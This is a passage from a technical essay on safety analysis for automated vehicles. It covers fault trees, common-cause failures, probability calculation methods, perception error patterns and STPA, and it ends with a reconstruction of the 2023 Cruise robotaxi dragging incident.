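Engineers sometimes design the rules to change with conditions. When the shuttle ignores its camera because of snow, {C, R, M} becomes {R, M}. In *Failure Logic Modelling*, Lisagor (2010) found that existing rule-based methods could not adequately handle systems that reconfigure themselves, and extended the methods to do so.

Both approaches require information about how components connect. FPTC assumes that engineers know every communication link in advance and that no new ones appear during operation. But components also affect each other through heat, vibration and the movement of the vehicle. For example, hard braking tips the shuttle's nose down and changes what the camera sees. Analysts can add such links to a dedicated safety model, but according to Sharvia and colleagues, models extended from a design are inadequate for unintended dependencies between seemingly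 unrelated components.

Stewart and colleagues describe two hydraulic pumps in the same compartment. The pumps exchange no data, but one explosion could disable both, so engineers have to declare the link by hand. The 2021 version of their tool accounted for such links when checking a requirement, but not when generating minimal cut sets. Someone who read only the cut sets could wrongly conclude that it would take two separate failures to disable both pumps.

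### When redundant components fail together

The shuttle's analyst faces the same problem with {C, R, M}. Let K be a cause that disables both detectors, and let C′ and R′ be their separate failures. Then C = C′ ∨ K and R = R′ ∨ K, so

C ∧ R = (C′ ∧ R′) ∨ K.

The tree gains the cut set {K, M}, which has two members instead of three. If K also disables the monitor, K alone is enough to cause the top event.

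Fog is probably not the right candidate for K, although it seems the obvious one. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reports that radar is highly resilient to bad weather, while fog impairs cameras and lidar. The shuttle's detectors may therefore fail independently enough in fog, with the radar still working after the camera has failed. An analyst who checked only the camera against the radar would miss a more worrying possible dependence, between the camera and the monitor. If the monitor's own sensor is a camera or a lidar, fog could disable C and M together, and any single failure of the radar, fusion or planner would then leave the shuttle without braking.

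Other causes could disable both detectors. Possenti and colleagues group sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. An analyst checking the shuttle for each group might find a bent bracket that misaligns both sensors, or a clock error that puts the wrong time on both reports. Both detectors may also miss wheelchair users if developers trained them on recordings with few wheelchair users. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) warns that engineers cannot assume neural networks fail independently, even when the networks use different data. Its experiments do not directly compare camera and radar detectors, so the shuttle's developers would have to test their own pair.

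*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that an analysis under ISO 26262 alone would typically leave out weather and glare. ISO 21448 suggests methods that include looking for common triggering conditions, and *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard's methods to a trajectory planner. One tree can serve both standards. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* lists insufficient performance of the learned component separately from random hardware failures. In the shuttle's tree, C would likewise split into "the camera breaks" and "the working camera detector misses the pedestrian", with fog and gaps in the training data under the second. Software can help organise the analysis, and FBK's *The xSAP safety analysis platform* lists common cause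 analysis among its functions, but a person still has to identify causes such as the bracket.

### Loops, order and runs of frames

A real shuttle would feed results back, for example by using a pedestrian's last known position to decide where to look next. FPTC can handle such a loop because it tracks only a limited number of deviations, and repeated runs eventually produce no new ones. The result shows that an error can return to where it started, but not whether it shrinks or grows on the way.

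A disturbance can grow even if every component recovers well by itself. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) studies software systems that each return to normal after a disturbance. If they depend on one another in a cycle, each may upset the next while recovering. In the shuttle, localisation might correct the vehicle's position from a map while the mapping software corrects the map from that position. After a jolt that throws both off, each could keep adjusting to the other's error. Engineers can look for this weakness by checking, for each pair of neighbours in the cycle, whether one component can push the next out of its normal state or keep it from getting closer to normal.

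The order of failures matters too. If the planner fails while the monitor works, the monitor stops the shuttle, and if the monitor then fails an hour later, it does no harm. The danger arises when the monitor fails before the planner. An ordinary fault tree treats the two orders alike and so overstates the danger. Pandora, an extension of HiP-HOPS, adds gates that take order into account.

Perception errors often become dangerous only when they repeat. Suppose the planner brakes only after three detections in a row, to avoid reacting to false detections, and the shuttle has 20 video frames before its last chance to stop. If the detector repeatedly detects the pedestrian in two frames and misses them in the third, it never triggers the brakes, although it is right in 14 of the 20 frames. It would trigger them just in time if it missed the pedestrian in the first 17 frames and detected them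 in the last three.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, therefore use patterns of errors in the fault tree instead of single failures. They start with dangerous behaviour, such as not braking for a stopped vehicle, and work back through the design to the error patterns that would produce it. One pattern they give is the total time an obstacle goes undetected. For the shuttle's planner, that measure would rank the two detectors in the wrong order, so the analyst has to derive the pattern from the planner's logic.

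Small errors can also add up even when the system detects every object. Suppose the camera records ten frames per second and its distance error grows by 20 centimetres in each of five frames. No measured position is off by more than a metre, but a stationary cyclist appears to be moving away at 2 metres per second. *The missing link* (2021) describes a similar case in which repeated position errors give an oncoming car the wrong speed, and the automated vehicle turns left in front of it.

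Later components can make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that attackers find it hard to fake a lidar object within five metres of a modern vehicle. A fake car farther away can still cause hard braking if it appears to move and lasts for several frames. The tracking software keeps tracking the fake car through frames where it is missing, and the prediction software extends the car's path until it seems about to collide with the vehicle.

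### What gives the gaps away in a review

Reviewers rarely have time to repeat an analysis, but some omissions leave visible signs.

| Method | What it can miss | Sign in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Failures in combination | The camera's row relies on the radar, and the radar's row relies on the camera |
| Fault tree | Common causes | An AND gate gives no reason why its inputs should fail independently |
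| FPTC and HiP-HOPS | Effects that depend on the size of an error or on the scene | One "wrong value" covers all distance errors, and one fusion rule covers sun and snow |
| Failure modes in a behavioural model | Failures nobody put in the library, and links outside the design | The library has a stuck sensor but no wet lens, and nothing records which parts share a compartment |

A long list of faults can also hide problems. For the requirement that an aircraft's wheels must not all brake unexpectedly, Stewart and colleagues obtained 8 single faults and 3,665 pairs that were probable enough to need examining by hand. Merging failure modes that cannot occur together, such as a valve stuck open and the same valve stuck closed, shortens the list. Model checkers also tend to produce flat fault trees, which connect the faults directly to the unwanted event and leave out the steps in between. A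 reviewer can pick a few cut sets and ask the designers to explain, component by component, how each one reaches the wheels. If they can't, either the model or their understanding of the shuttle is wrong.

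## Keeping the calculation within reach

The shuttle's four minimal cut sets are enough to work out how often it would fail to brake for an obstacle. If the components fail independently, the probability of each set is the product of its members' probabilities.

| Minimal cut set | Probability per hour |
|---|---|
| {B} | 10⁻⁶ |
| {F, M} | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ |
| {P, M} | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ |
| {C, R, M} | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰ |

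These add up to about 1.002 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the 10⁻⁸ target for ASIL D hardware. The brake controller accounts for 99.8% of the total. A camera detector that failed a tenth as often would reduce the total by less than 0.01%, while the same improvement in the brake controller would cut it almost to a tenth. Simple addition counts an hour twice if two of the sets occur in it, but here that changes the total by about one part in 70 million.

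The products also assume that every component is working at the start of the hour. If technicians check the monitor only once every 100 hours, it will be out of action about 0.5% of the time on average. The three sets that contain it will then contribute about 10⁻⁷ per hour instead of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹.

This sum is easy to calculate for six components. For the hundreds or thousands in a real system, the amount of computation needed depends on the kind of model.

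### What each kind of model costs

In *Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (2018), Antoine Rauzy, who develops software for fault tree analysis, sorts failure models into three classes and compares how much computation each class requires.

In Boolean models, such as fault trees and HiP-HOPS models, each component is in one of a few states, usually "working" or "failed", and a logical formula determines which combinations make the system fail. Deciding whether any combination does so is NP-complete for formulas in general. A computer can quickly check a given combination, but computer scientists generally believe that finding one that makes the system fail can take time that grows exponentially with the number of components. For a coherent model the question is trivial, because the analyst only has to check whether the system fails when every component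 has failed.

Calculating the exact probability is harder because the computer has to add up the probabilities of all the failing combinations instead of finding one. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Coherence alone does not make it easier, because counting the failing combinations of a coherent formula is just as hard.

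Finite state models add events that move the components from one state to another. They can represent repairs, the order of failures, or a backup that starts only when the main system stops. AltaRica models and the behavioural models used in model checking are of this kind. Deciding whether such a model can ever reach a failed state is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Within that memory limit, the computer may have to revisit the same states so often that the answer takes exponentially long.

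The probability of reaching a failed state is even harder to calculate, because every method takes exponential time in the worst case. Analysts can estimate it by simulating the system many times with random failures, but rare failures require very many runs. To observe about 100 failures, they would have to simulate 100 million hours if the failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 100 billion hours if it is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

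Models in the third class create new components as they run. The shuttle's tracking software does something similar when it starts a new record for each road user it detects. For these models, even whether a failure is possible is undecidable, which means that no program can answer the question correctly for every model, however long it runs. The analyst can keep the model finite by limiting it to, say, 50 tracked road users, but then has to show that a fifty-first would make no difference. Simulation is still possible, and Rauzy expects this class to become more important, though he thinks checking such models against reality will be seriously difficult.

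Most analysts stay with Boolean models because of these difficulties. They then tend to think about the system in Boolean terms from the start, according to Rauzy, and may never write down what they have simplified.

### Why rare failures make the problem manageable

The complexity results describe the hardest models in each class. A typical fault tree is easier to analyze because it is coherent and its components rarely fail, so the analyst can concentrate on small combinations of failures.

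Suppose that no component has a failure probability above 10⁻³. Any set of four failures then has a probability of at most 10⁻¹², and an analyst who discards everything below 10⁻¹¹ never has to look beyond sets of three. The number of such sets grows roughly with the cube of the number of components. This is polynomial growth, whereas the number of all possible combinations doubles with every component added. For a system with 261 possible faults, the figures are:

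| Combinations of 261 faults | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 33,930 |
| Triples | 2,929,290 |
| All subsets | about 3.7 × 10⁷⁸ |

The analyst can skip larger sets that contain a known cut set only because the model is coherent. In a noncoherent model, an extra failure might prevent the accident. For example, the shuttle might fail to detect a pedestrian but still brake in time because it falsely detects an obstacle. Minimal cut sets represent a coherent model exactly, but they can greatly overestimate the probability of failure in a noncoherent one.

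A threshold of this kind, called a cut-off, can also hide a large risk. If a system has 1,000 single faults with a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, a program with a cut-off of 10⁻⁹ will discard them all and report zero, although their probabilities add up to 9 × 10⁻⁷. The remedy is to keep a running total of the discarded probabilities and report an upper bound as well as an estimate.

Without that total, adding detail to a model can make the system look safer. With a cut-off of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the shuttle's set {F, M} counts, because its probability is 10⁻⁹. If engineers replace "fusion fails" with four separate causes of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ each, each cause combined with a monitor failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. All four combinations then fall below the cut-off, and the whole 10⁻⁹ disappears even though the shuttle has not changed. Rauzy calls this the model refinement paradox, and points out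 that a larger model also often forces the analyst to raise the cut-off, because it generates more cut sets than the computer can hold. The paradox is a particular danger for perception, where analysts have good reason to split "missed pedestrian" into many situations.

### Exact answers from decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram gives the exact probability without a cut-off. It turns the fault tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about components. For the shuttle, the first question is whether the brake controller has failed. If it has, the shuttle will not brake. If not, the next question is whether the monitor has failed. If the monitor works, the shuttle is safe. If it has failed, the questions continue through the planner, fusion, camera and radar. These six questions cover all 64 combinations of working and failed components.

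At each question about a component E, the program combines the results of the two branches:

p = p(E) × p(system fails if E has failed) + (1 − p(E)) × p(system fails if E works).

The calculation starts from the last question and works back to the shuttle's 1.002 × 10⁻⁶. This takes little time once the diagram exists. Building the diagram is harder, because a poor order of questions can make it too large for the computer's memory, and finding the best order is NP-hard. Even so, the method is in everyday use. Ansys' *Quantitative FTA*, the documentation for a commercial tool, gives decision diagrams as the default and truncated cut sets as an option. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from an American research institute for the power industry, still teaches cut sets as an approximate solution to a fault tree.

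How hard a fault tree is to calculate depends less on its size than on whether any event or gate feeds into more than one place. If none does, a program can work up from the bottom, multiplying at AND gates and combining at OR gates, in time proportional to the size of the tree. The shuttle's tree meets this condition until the analyst adds a common cause. Suppose each detector fails separately with probability 10⁻³, and a bent bracket, K, disables both with probability 10⁻⁴. Each detector then has a total failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two totals gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for losing both, but this treats the bent bracket as an independent event for each detector. The correct probability is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, more than 80 times as high.

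Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2023), in *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials*, avoids this error by keeping K as a symbol during the calculation and replacing K × K with K. With c for each detector's separate failure probability, the calculation for the two detectors is

(c + (1 − c)K)² = c² + 2c(1 − c)K + (1 − c)²K = c² + (1 − c²)K.

The program substitutes the number for K only when K can no longer reappear. In a tree with n nodes, of which s are shared (they feed into more than one place), the number of steps grows at worst in proportion to n(s + 1)4ˢ. Each additional shared node can roughly quadruple the work, and the factor 4ˢ reaches about a million with ten shared nodes and about a trillion with twenty. On 128 random trees with an average of 4 shared nodes, this method was faster than Storm, a leading tool that uses decision diagrams, in 95% of cases. On another 128 with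 about 10 shared nodes, Storm was faster in 76%, although those trees were smaller.

Splitting a tree into parts also helps. *Hybrid Fault Tree Analysis in SCRAM++* (Afshan, Bodda and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses an algorithm for each part, then replaces the part with a single event of the same probability. The program completed all nine of the randomly generated trees it was tested on, which had 100 to 3,000 basic events, while ordinary decision diagrams failed on five of them.

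The new program was up to 54,000 times as fast as MOCUS, a 1970s algorithm that starts from the unwanted event and replaces each gate with its inputs. As *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains, MOCUS keeps the inputs of an AND gate together in one row of a table but adds new rows for an OR gate, so the table can become very long. Compared with a more compact type of decision diagram, the new program had a median speedup of only about 1.2, and it was slower on three of the nine trees. When Afshan and colleagues changed about half of the gates to versions containing NOT, which removes coherence, ordinary decision diagrams solved only the two smallest of the four trees reported.

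Other recent work tries to find the cut sets faster. *Fast-MCS* (2026), a tool for communication networks, starts from the sets of working nodes that keep a connection open and uses logic to convert them into sets of failures that break it. *Quantum Annealing Approaches for Minimal Cut Set Identification in Fault Trees* (Saidi, Deleplanque and colleagues, 2026) used quantum hardware to sample cut sets. The samples included a good variety, but hardware limits prevented a complete list in larger cases. An incomplete list is of little use for certification unless the analyst can say how much probability the missing sets could add.

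### An aircraft brake with 261 faults

A program can provide that assurance while it is still searching. *Efficient Anytime Techniques for Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) tested such a program on three families of aviation models. The hardest was an aircraft wheel-brake model that FBK had developed with Boeing. It is a finite state model, much richer than a fault tree, with 261 possible faults and 1,482 variables describing the system's state.

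The program first uses a model checker to look for single faults that can cause the unwanted event. Whenever it finds one, coherence allows it to exclude every larger combination containing that fault. Once the model checker has proved that no other single fault can cause the event, the program moves on to pairs, then triples, and so on.

The program keeps two bounds on the probability of the event. The lower bound is the probability that at least one of the cut sets found so far occurs. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of all the combinations it has proved harmless. The gap between the bounds comes only from the larger combinations it has not yet examined. These are very improbable if faults are rare, so the bounds soon converge. The table shows one case.

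| Faults per set | Sets of this size found | Time elapsed | Lower bound (× 10⁻¹⁰) | Upper bound (× 10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 seconds | 4.499980 | 47.856863 |
| 3 | 627 | 28 seconds | 4.505204 | 4.536823 |
| 4 | 629 | 97 seconds | 4.505205 | 4.505223 |
| 5 (unfinished) | 38,950 | 59 minutes | 4.505205 | 4.505223 |

The program completed the full list of cut sets within the one-hour limit in only 6 of the 28 wheel-brake cases. Two older methods based on decision diagrams completed none. But in the case shown, the bounds differed by only 0.0004% after 97 seconds, and running for the rest of the hour did not visibly narrow them. Engineers don't know the failure probabilities of brake parts that precisely, so finishing the list would have been pointless for this purpose.

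In one case that Bozzano and colleagues report, the bounds stayed far apart. The smallest cut sets contained six faults, and after eight minutes the probability lay between 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ and 3.6 × 10⁻²². The upper bound was more than three million times the lower one and did not change in the remaining 52 minutes. This hardly matters for certification because even the upper bound is far below any requirement. Both figures are doubtful mainly because the calculation treats the faults as independent and leaves common causes to other techniques. If a maintenance error could damage all six parts with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁵, it would be far more likely to cause the failure than anything the program found.

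### How errors in the inputs multiply

Precise bounds are useful only if the probabilities that go into the calculation are about right. Rauzy examined this with three models of accidents at nuclear power plants, containing between 1,733 and 2,816 basic events. His program, running on an ordinary PC with 8 GB of memory, found 17.6 million minimal cut sets for the smallest model in less than five minutes. But three of them, involving four basic events, accounted for about three quarters of the accident probability. Another 218 events appeared in no cut set, even at the lowest cut-off.

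Rauzy then changed all the input probabilities together. Raising them by 10% increased the accident probabilities by roughly 30%, 60% and 40%. Doubling them multiplied the results by 10, 26 and 17. The results grow faster than the inputs because doubling every input multiplies the probability of a cut set with three members by 8 and that of one with four members by 16. Rauzy considers an error of a factor of two realistic, given how little engineers know about some of these probabilities.

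The shuttle looks less sensitive only because its design is worse, with one component, the brake controller, accounting for nearly all of the total. If all six failure probabilities double, the total also roughly doubles, to 2.009 × 10⁻⁶. If the brake controller could not fail, the same doubling would raise the total from 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁹, more than four times as much. Engineers reach very low failure probabilities by combining redundant components, so the designs with the lowest calculated probabilities are often those that depend most on accurate inputs.

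Analysts can at least show this uncertainty in the result. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) replaces each probability with a range of more and less plausible values, and proves that existing fault tree algorithms can carry these ranges through to the unwanted event. Doing the same efficiently with full probability distributions is still an open problem. Rauzy suggests studying the few events that dominate the result. This is easiest for the smallest nuclear model, where four events account for most of the probability. In the other two models, the cut sets that make up 50% to 60% of the probability involve 76 and 149 events. Importance rankings can also change erratically with the cut-off, so the analyst should check that the same events stay at the top.

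### Where perception breaks the assumptions

The shuttle's chips and valves are much like the parts of an aircraft brake. They usually either work or fail, they seldom fail, and engineers have records of similar parts. The shuttle's detectors differ in all three respects.

Werling and colleagues observe that modern perception components always have some error, best described by a continuous distribution, but do not often fail outright. An analyst can turn this error into a yes-or-no event by setting a limit. If the shuttle needs 12 metres to stop and brakes when the detector reports an obstacle 15 metres away, the detector fails if it overstates the distance by more than 25%. But the limit changes with speed and road surface, so the analyst needs several events for one detector, and the same low sun may cause all of them. Werling and colleagues therefore use Bayesian networks, diagrams of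 how the probability of one event depends on others. In their camera example, errors in an object's position and velocity are correlated, so an analyst cannot simply multiply their probabilities.

Perception failures may also be too common for the usual shortcuts. Rauzy puts the limit for adding up cut set probabilities at component probabilities of roughly 10⁻². For example, a vehicle that brakes only if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian will fail to brake if any two miss. With a miss probability of 10⁻³ per sensor, adding the probabilities of the three pairs is almost exactly right. If thick fog raises the miss probability to 0.5, and the sensors still miss independently, the sum is 0.75 while the true probability is 0.5. A common refinement, the min cut upper bound, treats the three pairs as independent and gives 0.58. High failure probabilities also make the cut-off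 less effective. If each of 261 faults had a probability of 0.1, a cut-off of 10⁻¹¹ would exclude only sets of twelve or more, leaving about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ sets of eleven.

Nuclear analysts have a similar problem with earthquakes, which are rare but can make many components likely to fail at once. *Application of Binary Decision Diagram Approach for Fault Tree Quantification* (Boufenar and Merrouche, 2025) uses decision diagrams for this reason to analyse a research reactor. *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026) describes a program for lists of cut sets too long for a complete diagram. The program builds a diagram from the most important sets and adds most of the others in simplified groups. It also keeps track of events that cannot happen together, so that it does not count them twice. Vehicle developers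 could use the same method for weather, since a street cannot have thick fog and dazzling sun at the same time.

These shortcuts at least overestimate the risk when failures are likely, but assuming independence can lead to a serious underestimate. Suppose the shuttle drives in fog for 1% of its hours, and its monitor relies on a lidar that also works badly in fog.

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
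| Share of operating hours | 99% | 1% |
| Camera misses an obstacle (C), per hour | 10⁻³ | 0.5 |
| Radar misses an obstacle (R), per hour | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Monitor fails to demand a stop (M), per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 0.3 |
| Shuttle does not brake, per hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Weighted by hours, the overall probability is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the foggy 1% of hours contributes around 60% of it. An analyst who averaged each component's failure probability over all weather and multiplied the averages as if they were independent would get only 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. With the brake controller left out of the calculation, the averages understate the probability by a factor of about 19.

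Calculating fog separately amounts to making it the first question in the decision diagram. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) gives a more general method, extending decision diagrams to components whose failures depend on one another. Both approaches require the analyst to know about the dependence, which may be harder to notice than fog. Possenti and colleagues note that a calibration fault can shift positions throughout the system while each sensor still appears healthy, and that delayed or frozen data can corrupt the inputs before fusion starts. Counting sensors is also not enough to judge redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging it by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, because cameras, lidars and radars each supply only part of the information. Coverage can also vary around the vehicle, so a shuttle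 with two good forward sensors may have only one that detects a cyclist beside the rear door.

A perception system that wrongly assumes its errors are independent can sometimes compensate by being more cautious. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested this with a method that keeps a set of possible states of the world instead of a single best guess. The experiment gave the method the correct error rate for each feature, but let a hidden disturbance affect several features at once. The set still included the true state as often as intended, but grew to up to 4.6 times the necessary size. A shuttle that worked this way might slow down for people who were not there. A fault tree has no comparable safeguard, so the same mistake makes its calculated failure probability too low.

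Treating each kind of scene separately would remove much of the dependence. The 480 combinations of road user, weather, light and road layout in the earlier example would need 480 runs of a small fault tree, which a computer could finish in seconds. But each run needs failure probabilities measured in that kind of scene. To show with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. For 480 kinds of scene, that is 1.44 million encounters, and measuring how often the camera and the monitor fail together would take more. Some kinds of scene, such as wheelchair users crossing in snow at night, may not occur 3,000 times in the life of the fleet.

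## Finding harm when every part works as specified

Every cut set in the shuttle's fault tree contains at least one failed component, so the tree leaves out unintended interactions between working components. In one such interaction, the planner brakes gently for a cyclist, the monitor overrides it, and a van hits the shuttle from behind.

The planner and the monitor are functions in one vehicle, but harmful interactions can also arise between vehicles, for example when forty shuttles avoid a traffic jam by taking the same narrow street. Others arise between the system and the people around it. Pedestrians who have learned that the shuttle always stops may begin to step out when it is too close to stop. An analyst would find neither problem in the design documents for a single shuttle.

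### The shuttle, step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of components. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) divides it into four steps: identify losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur.

For the shuttle, the losses could be injury to someone outside it, injury to a passenger, and harm to a person whose ambulance it blocks. Three hazards could lead to these losses: the shuttle may approach a person with too little room to stop, brake too sharply for the traffic behind, or stand in a dangerous place such as a railway crossing.

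The control structure is a diagram of who commands what and the information that comes back. This table lists what it contains for the shuttle, including a remote operator and a planner that also steers and accelerates.

| Controller | Control actions | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Brake, accelerate, steer | Obstacles from fusion, speed |
| Monitor | Emergency stop | Distance to the nearest object, from its own sensor |
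| Brake controller | Apply pressure | Wheel speed |
| Remote operator | Hold the shuttle, release it | Video, slightly delayed |

Each controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, which may be wrong or incomplete. The table shows that the monitor's model is incomplete, because the monitor receives no information about what the planner is doing or what is behind the shuttle.

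In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For the monitor's emergency stop, the entries might be:

| Way of being unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No stop, although the planner has missed a pedestrian | Too little room to stop |
| Provided | A stop while the planner is slowing safely for a cyclist and a van is close behind | Braking too sharply |
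| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | A stop that begins only when the shuttle is on a railway crossing | Standing in a dangerous place |
| Ended too soon or applied too long | The brakes release while a child is still in front of the shuttle | Too little room to stop |

The fault tree contains the missing stop, as M, but not the stop that endangers the van.

The fourth step is to explain how that stop could happen. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 12 metres per second and can stop in 12 metres at that speed. A cyclist ahead is riding at 5 metres per second. When the gap is 24 metres, the planner starts to slow the shuttle by 2 metres per second every second, which would let it settle just under 12 metres behind the cyclist. But the monitor applies full braking if the gap falls below 14 metres. By then the shuttle has slowed to 8 metres per second and is in no danger of hitting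 anyone. The van is 8 metres behind at the same speed. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it covers 12 metres before it starts to brake, so it hits the shuttle even if its brakes are just as good.

The explanation suggests basing the monitor's decision on the time left before a collision. At the moment of the unwanted stop, the shuttle was almost five seconds from reaching the cyclist at its current closing speed. With a limit of 1.2 seconds, the monitor would ignore the cyclist and still stop the shuttle for a standing pedestrian. But if cautious engineers chose two seconds, the monitor would brake 24 metres from that pedestrian, while the planner doesn't act until 15 metres. Every ordinary stop for a pedestrian would then become an emergency stop.

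### How the work grows

The shuttle's four controllers have seven control actions in total, and each action can be unsafe in four ways, which gives 28 questions. The answers depend on the situation. If the analyst considers whether someone is in the path, whether a vehicle is close behind, whether the shuttle is on a railway crossing and whether passengers are standing, there are 16 contexts and 448 questions. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number. If the analyst instead used the 480 combinations of road user, weather, light and road layout from the earlier example, there would be 13,440 questions.

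Many entries take only a moment to assess. For example, failing to make an emergency stop on an empty road harms nobody. The analyst can also begin with a coarse control structure and add detail where it affects safety, as Diemert and Weber recommend.

A system that changes its own behaviour adds controllers to the analysis. For example, the function that makes the shuttle ignore its camera in snow controls the perception system and needs its own entries. Diemert and Weber sort such changes by their effect on safety. Some do not affect safety functions, and others are safe in all conditions. Ignoring the camera is safe only in certain conditions, such as when the radar works, so the shuttle has to check those conditions before it switches. If the system can create new configurations while running, the analyst cannot list them in advance, and the system has to assess each one during operation.

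### Why priority rules do not settle it

Engineers call this general difficulty the feature interaction problem. Telephone companies met it when they added services such as call waiting and call forwarding, which each worked alone but could conflict over the same incoming call. A system with n functions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 45 for ten functions and 780 for forty. Even checking every pair may not be enough, because a battery, for example, might supply any two of three functions at once but not all three.

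Ranking the functions so that the higher one takes precedence settles any conflict between the monitor and the planner, but it can still leave the shuttle in danger. Suppose the shuttle's engineers rank the emergency stop highest and make it last until the remote operator releases the brakes. If a pedestrian walks in front of the shuttle on a railway crossing, the shuttle stops and stays on the tracks until the operator acts, even after the pedestrian has moved on.

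The engineers might therefore let "clear the crossing" override "wait for release". But if the shuttle has hit the pedestrian, it may now drive off with a person underneath. Giving "stay still after a collision" the highest priority prevents that, but a shuttle that has hit a fallen branch would then stay in the path of a train. No fixed ranking of these rules is right in both cases, because the safe choice depends on what the shuttle has hit, and the shuttle may not have that information.

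### The Cruise robotaxi that stopped and then moved

A real vehicle faced almost this choice in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

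| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the taxi's lane. The taxi predicts that she will be clear in time and accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she pauses in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it. Braking at once would have avoided contact |
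| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its collision detector registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The engineering firm Exponent found that the taxi pulled over because it had classified the collision as a side impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A location error contributed. The taxi did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

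Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but the collision detector misclassified the collision, and Cruise recalled its software. This was an interaction because the misclassification would have done little harm if the taxi had stayed still after every collision. The pull-over function did what its designers wanted after a side impact, which was to get the vehicle out of traffic. An analyst studying that function alone might have listed only the cases in which the taxi failed to pull over.

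The detector's mistake also had an ordinary explanation. The taxi's body blocked the lidars' view of much of the area close to the vehicle, and the software had lost track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. The dragging ended because a wheel slipped against her body and the vehicle responded by slowing down. Without that response, the dragging might have continued for up to 30 metres.

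An analyst could have found the problem in the third step of STPA. "Pull over after a collision" is a control action, and the analyst has to ask when it would be unsafe. One answer is "when a person is under the vehicle or against it". The analyst can give that answer without imagining how the person got there, which matters because Cruise staff, discussing whether the taxi could have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash, called the scenario an "insane hypothetical".

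In the fourth step, the analyst would ask why the taxi might pull over with someone underneath, and what information it would need to avoid doing so. Remote staff could have helped, but they connected a few seconds after the impact, and the taxi waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before moving again. The taxi should therefore be required to stay still after hitting something that may be a person until somebody has checked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

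This entry is much easier to write after the crash. The commissioned reports do not cover Cruise's safety engineering, so outsiders cannot tell whether its analysts considered it. They may have done so but given more weight to the opposite entry, "does not pull over", since a stationary taxi blocks traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis could have pushed the design toward pulling over.

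Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and reported in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that all of them had the defect. It also estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened again once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At an average of 20 mph, that is between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 20 to 200 times the 10⁻⁸ that ASIL D allows for hardware failures. The hardware could have met that target comfortably without changing this risk.

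The control structure should also include the people who run the service. Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the incident team in San Francisco rated the crash as minor and did not raise it to the highest level until two hours afterwards. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at the company did.

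### When a whole fleet asks for help

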